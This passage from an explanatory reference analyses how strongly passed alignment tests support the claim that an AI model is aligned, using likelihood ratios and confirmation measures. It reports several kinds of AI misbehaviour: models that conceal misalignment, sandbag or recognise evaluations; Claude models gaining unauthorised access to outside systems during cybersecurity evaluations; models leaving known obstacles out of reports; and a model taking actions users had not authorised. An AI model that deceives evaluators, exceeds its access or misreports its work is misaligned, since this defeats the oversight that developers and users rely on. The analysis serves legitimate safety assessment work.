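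The calculation shows why the first stage is needed. Suppose testing leaves an assessor 95% confident that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the program text would by itself leave her 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the 2025 report multiplies the doubts, 5% and 10%, to get a combined confidence of 99.5%. Bayes' theorem gives almost the same answer, 99.4%, if she starts from even odds. But if she was already 90% confident before seeing either result, the analysis has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the first stage should have excluded it and her confidence should be 95%.

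The two stages also catch different mistakes about alignment. The easy test at the start of this reference, which took a developer from 0.95 to 0.951, leaves a high posterior but would fail the first stage. The sceptic's pass, with a likelihood ratio of 25, would get through the first stage, but its posterior of 0.202 would not justify releasing the system. The first stage works best with a measure that ignores the prior, since the second stage already accounts for it. As noted earlier, a cutoff of 0.1 on D would exclude any evidence the optimist could receive, even a proof.

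### Whether the measures concur

In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby thought that the choice of measure would seldom matter. They knew that the measures can rank cases differently, but held that the goal in assurance is strong confirmation, on which the measures "are likely to concur". Their 2024 paper repeats this view and assigns probabilities to words, which can be used to test it: "very confident" means 0.99, "confident" 0.9, "neutral" 0.5, "surprised" 0.1 and "very surprised" 0.01.

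The table gives scores for three moves along this scale. The last column uses a measure that the 2022 report takes from Shogenji, 1 − log P(H | E) / log P(H). He wanted the conjunction of two independent claims to score above a given level whenever both claims do.

| Assessor's view of the claim | D | R (log, base 10) | Likelihood ratio | Z | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very surprised → surprised | 0.09 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
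| Neutral → confident | 0.40 | 0.26 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Confident → very confident | 0.09 | 0.04 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

R is highest for the first move, D for the second, and Z and Shogenji's measure for the third, while the likelihood ratio differs little between them. The 2024 paper calls the score of 0.26 on R "rather lukewarm", but an assessor who starts neutral can never get above 0.30 on R, even from a proof, so 0.26 is close to the maximum. The same move has a likelihood ratio of 9, just short of Jeffreys's threshold for strong evidence.

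The paper's view is easier to defend if "strong" evidence means evidence that takes a claim from neutral or below to "very confident". Any such move scores at least 0.49 on D, 99 on the likelihood ratio and 0.98 on Z, and from a neutral start R is close to its maximum. This probably describes much of the evidence the paper is about, where one careful analysis provides nearly all the support for one narrow claim. But if a developer already considers an AI system 95% likely to be aligned, another passed test can't be strong evidence in this sense, because the claim starts well above neutral.

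A better reason for using several measures is that each requires different estimates from the assessor. R, for example, equals both the posterior divided by the prior and the likelihood divided by the overall probability of the evidence. If a tester says that a pass would raise her probability for the hypothesis from 0.6 to 0.9, R is 1.5. But if she also expects a pass with probability 0.76, R can't be more than about 1.32, because the likelihood can't exceed 1, so at least one of her estimates is wrong.

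### What developers conclude from alignment tests

Developers' own conclusions in 2026 are often about risk rather than the strength of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, maintains an earlier assessment that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". A claim like this resembles a posterior combined with an estimate of harm. It could be true even if the tests of Opus 5.5 provided no evidence for it, because the risk might have been low before testing or safeguards might limit the damage.

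Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had reported a change in risk, from "very low" to "low", and attributed it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents lowered Anthropic's confidence, but it still did not consider the risk high. Similarly, the Austrian bottle lowered the probability of red wine, but red remained more likely.

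Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains a third kind of statement, which reports an absence of findings. It says that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". How much this supports alignment depends on how likely the tests were to reveal such a property if the model had one. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) similarly says that the company has "no evidence" that its deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of an aim of their own.

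The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Thezvi thinks tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground.

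A pass is weaker evidence of alignment when a larger share of misaligned systems would also pass. The same score can therefore be stronger evidence of alignment for one model than for another.

None of these statements is a claim that a pass was strong evidence of alignment. Some of the longer documents do separate the quantities such a claim would need. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues from prior expectations, an alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. In the terms used here, these are the prior, the evidence, and a reason to think a misaligned model would seldom have produced the same evidence.

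The company's later *Risk Report* from August (Anthropic, 2026) judges it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment affects a model's behaviour generally but has gone unnoticed. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way the company trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Each ground alone supports a verdict of "unlikely" at most. Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they could not easily all mislead for the same reason. But experience with earlier models consists partly of tests they passed, which a model concealing its misalignment would also have passed.

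In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company. One of them is Apollo Research. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question bears on the false-pass rate, because if that reasoning is easy to miss, finding no subversion in strong tests or internal use is weak evidence that there was none.

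Bad results have had more immediate effects than good ones. OpenAI says it paused internal deployment of a new model built for long tasks after the model took actions that users had not authorised. The company then rebuilt its safeguards and turned the failures into new tests. A developer can act on a failure like this without calculating anything, because it shows that the system sometimes does what it should not. But to rely on a pass, the developer needs to know how often a system with the fault would have passed.

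### What is known about false-pass rates

Published work measures parts of the false-pass rate, but not the rate itself. One part is whether a model can hide a harmful aim at all. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), using models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most capable models solved two of five challenges that required evading oversight and three of eleven that required working out facts about their own situation.

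The researchers instructed the models to be stealthy or to break rules, so the results measure ability, not inclination. The paper concludes that these models could not cause severe harm by scheming even if they were misaligned. By its criterion, the same conclusion would apply to any model that solved fewer than 80% of the challenges in at least one of the two groups. This isn't evidence that the models are aligned, since an aligned model and a misaligned one might be equally bad at stealth.

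An inability result can still make other tests better evidence, because a model that can't hide its aims can't be concealing them. It therefore raises the limit that possible concealment puts on the strength of evidence from every behavioural test. Suppose that results like these led the tester in the running example to cut the prior of concealment from 0.1 to 0.01 and move the other 0.09 to open misalignment. The likelihood ratio of a pass on the original test would rise from 2.5 to 4.5. On a test that openly misaligned systems pass only 1% of the time, it would rise from 3.9 to 29.

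This argument can't safely be applied to newer models. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that they took no measures against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model that was good at concealment but hid that skill would have produced the same low scores. Models' abilities have also changed since 2025, and the researchers expected situational awareness to improve soon.

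One of their challenges comes close to measuring a false-pass rate directly. An AI assistant with secret instructions to get the less qualified applicant hired helped a person choose between job applicants. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the saboteur, participants were not suspicious in about 83% of 109 trials. With a neutral assistant, almost nobody was suspicious. If we count a lack of suspicion as a pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in favour of an honest assistant. These participants were making a decision under time pressure, not auditing the assistant, so we can infer little about trained investigators from this figure. It does show that a clean record can be weak evidence of honesty when the people keeping it aren't looking for sabotage.

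On another challenge, several models each failed all 50 attempts, and the researchers give 7.1% as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate. This limits the chance that one of those models would succeed at that task. It can't show what share of misaligned models a test would catch, because repeating a test on one model doesn't sample different misaligned models.

### Models that recognise the test

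Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic measures it by having an investigator examine a model's internal states during automated audits, after which a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the recognition is connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the company's figures for four systems:

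| System | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These are not false-pass rates, because a choice influenced by recognizing the test may have been harmless, and a system that behaves well for good reasons can also notice a test. cheema thinks the main gap is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The same question applies to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi finds that the model's evaluation awareness is much higher than before, with evidence in both directions about how much this matters.

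The missing number could make a large difference. Suppose a misaligned system recognises 43% of audits as tests and shows its flaw in 80% of the transcripts where it doesn't. If recognition doesn't change its behaviour, one clean transcript has a likelihood ratio of 5. If it hides the flaw whenever it recognises the test, the false-pass rate is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.2, or 0.544, and the ratio falls to 1.84.

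As with imperfect concealment earlier, more transcripts would help only if the system recognised tests by chance. Ten clean transcripts would then favour alignment by about 440 to 1, but they would add nothing if the system recognised exactly the scenarios that could reveal its aim. The overall share of recognised tests therefore matters less than which tests the system recognises and what it does differently in them.

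Training against bad behaviour raises the same doubt. In the 2025 work with Apollo Research, OpenAI trained two of its models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the results may be distorted because models are getting better at recognising evaluations. If better aims and better recognition of tests would each have produced the same fall, the fall does not change the odds between the two explanations.

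### A search that missed a case

Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents is a real example of a check that is known to have missed an incident. In each incident, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during an evaluation. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The search left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

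The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review, which found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. Because those four were already known, they can serve as a small test of the search. But a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, four successes can't rule out a miss rate of up to 53%.

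Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the four cases as independent. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the broader search. The search might have had more trouble finding a different kind of incident.

### From catch rates to likelihood ratios

The most direct way to estimate a false-pass rate is to build misaligned models on purpose. Developers can train hidden flaws into models and give the models to auditors who don't know what to look for. The share of these models that the auditors clear is the estimate.

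Suppose an audit wrongly flags 10% of aligned systems and so passes 90% of them. On Kass and Raftery's scale, "strong" evidence starts at a likelihood ratio of 20. For a pass to reach that threshold, the audit can pass at most 4.5% of misaligned systems (0.9/20), so it must catch at least 95.5% of them.

Now suppose that a developer plants flaws in ten models and the auditors catch all ten. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n out of n is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

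(1 − m)¹⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

With a miss rate of 26%, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9/0.26, or about 3.5. To bring the upper bound on the miss rate down to 4.5%, the auditors would have to catch every one of about 66 cases. If they missed one, they would need 104 cases.

| Planted cases, all caught | Upper bound on miss rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass at that bound |
|---|---|---|
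| 4 | 53% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 26% | 3.5 |
| 32 | 8.9% | 10.1 |
| 66 | 4.4% | 20.3 |

These ratios are conservative because they use the highest miss rate that the data don't exclude. A Bayesian would instead average over the possible miss rates. If every miss rate seemed equally probable beforehand, the expected rate after ten catches out of ten would be 1/12, and the likelihood ratio would be 10.8. Reaching 20 would then take only 21 planted cases. Ten catches out of ten can therefore give a ratio of 3.5 or 10.8, depending on whether one wants a safe lower figure or a best estimate from a particular prior. The lower figure seems fairer to publish when others have to rely on a claim of strong evidence.

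The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure, since nobody has a collection of systems known to be aligned. An error in this rate changes the strength of evidence from a failure much more than from a pass. If aligned systems failed 20% of the time instead of 10%, the ratio for a pass after ten planted cases would fall only from 3.5 to 3.1, but the ratio against alignment after a failure would halve, from 7.4 to 3.7.

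If a test has a 10% false alarm rate and has caught ten misaligned systems out of ten, that is enough to show that a failure favours misalignment by at least 7.4 to 1, but only that a pass favours alignment by at least 3.5 to 1. Developers therefore have a reason, apart from the higher stakes, to react more to one failure than to one pass.

### The same passes on D, R and Z

The next table scores a pass for the sceptic, the undecided assessor and the optimist, with likelihood ratios of 3.5 and 20.

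| Catch record | Prior | Posterior | D | R | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.777 | 0.277 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.035 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| 66 of 66 | 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.158 | 16.8 | 0.16 |
| 66 of 66 | 0.5 | 0.952 | 0.452 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| 66 of 66 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.047 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

All three measures give the pass a higher score when the audit has the better record, but they differ in how much the extra 56 planted cases raise that score. For the optimist, D rises only from 0.035 to 0.047 and R barely changes. Yet his remaining probability of misalignment falls from 1.5% to 0.3%, which could well matter if misalignment would be catastrophic. D rises much more for the sceptic, but he still thinks the system is probably misaligned.

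These measures give little support to a developer's claim that passing a test with ten planted cases is strong evidence. The ratio of 3.5 is just inside Jeffreys's second grade, "substantial", and below both published thresholds for "strong". Z looks better at 0.70 for the optimist, but he started with only 5% doubt. With 66 cases, the claim meets Kass and Raftery's standard for anyone who accepts that the planted flaws are like the real ones.

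### Why planted flaws may not represent natural ones

That condition is hard to meet. People who plant flaws choose ones they know how to plant, and these may also be the ones that auditors know how to find. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 lists the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned research models among its reasons for expecting little misalignment. If such models are hard to make on purpose, they may also be hard to produce by accident, which is a reason to give them a low prior. But the same difficulty means that few planted flaws will be subtle, so a good catch rate is weakest as evidence about subtle flaws, which auditors are most likely to miss.

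Natural flaws are also likely to be harder to find than planted ones. Developers test systems throughout training and correct the faults they see, so any misalignment left at the final audit has survived those checks. A flaw planted shortly before the audit may not have been through them.

Planted flaws may also share a training method. If developers made 66 flawed models with ten training recipes, and the auditors' success depended mostly on the recipe, their record would be little stronger evidence than ten successes in ten tests.

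One can allow for these doubts by assuming that a share of natural misalignment is of a kind that the planted cases don't include and the audit never catches. One also assumes that the audit catches the rest as often as its record of 66 out of 66 guarantees.

| Share of natural flaws the audit can't catch | False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 20.3 |
| 5% | 9.2% | 9.8 |
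| 20% | 23.6% | 3.8 |

An uncatchable share of 5% halves the ratio, and a share of 20% removes nearly all the benefit of going from ten planted cases to 66. More planted cases of the same kind can't fix this, because the uncatchable share alone caps the ratio. A developer would do better to have a different team plant flaws by new methods, or to use an audit that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

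### Whether alignment tests give only weak support

Current alignment tests arguably give only weak support, because models increasingly recognise tests, the effect of that recognition on their behaviour is mostly unknown, and planted cases are least representative of the flaws that an audit would miss. If so, a developer who judges the risk to be low must be relying heavily on a prior or on safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's comment on a later Anthropic system card, tentatively accepts the verdict of low misalignment risk but complains that developers collect a great deal of data "and then we vibe". Without stated likelihoods, a reader can't tell how much of the verdict came from the tests.

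Perhaps the best reply is OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), which describes three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. OpenAI accepts that each has gaps. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна notes in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* that fixed tests cover only known risks in chosen settings, and that an audit depends on the auditors' access and resources and doesn't show how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI argues that the three approaches together are more convincing than any one of them.

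It also has some evidence that behaviour in tests is connected with behaviour elsewhere. When a model's developers improved its results on tests derived from real incidents, the model also became safer in actual use. РБК-Україна reports an OpenAI study in which models that reasoned more about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. If these models had been behaving well only for the test, one would expect them to obey warnings more often in the test cases.

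The reply is convincing about open misalignment. If test scores correlate with conduct in real use, a pass supports good behaviour in at least some situations that the test didn't include. The earlier example of untested situations lacked this connection. Monitoring also adds a different kind of evidence, so it won't necessarily fail when the tests do.

It is less convincing about concealment. A system waiting for an opportunity to do serious harm would behave well in ordinary use as well as in tests, because it has the same reasons to avoid notice in both. Good conduct in both would therefore leave the odds between concealment and alignment unchanged, just as passing a single test does. Evidence could change those odds if a concealing system could not easily have produced it. Examples include a reliable reading of the system's internal states or good grounds for thinking that it cannot hide.
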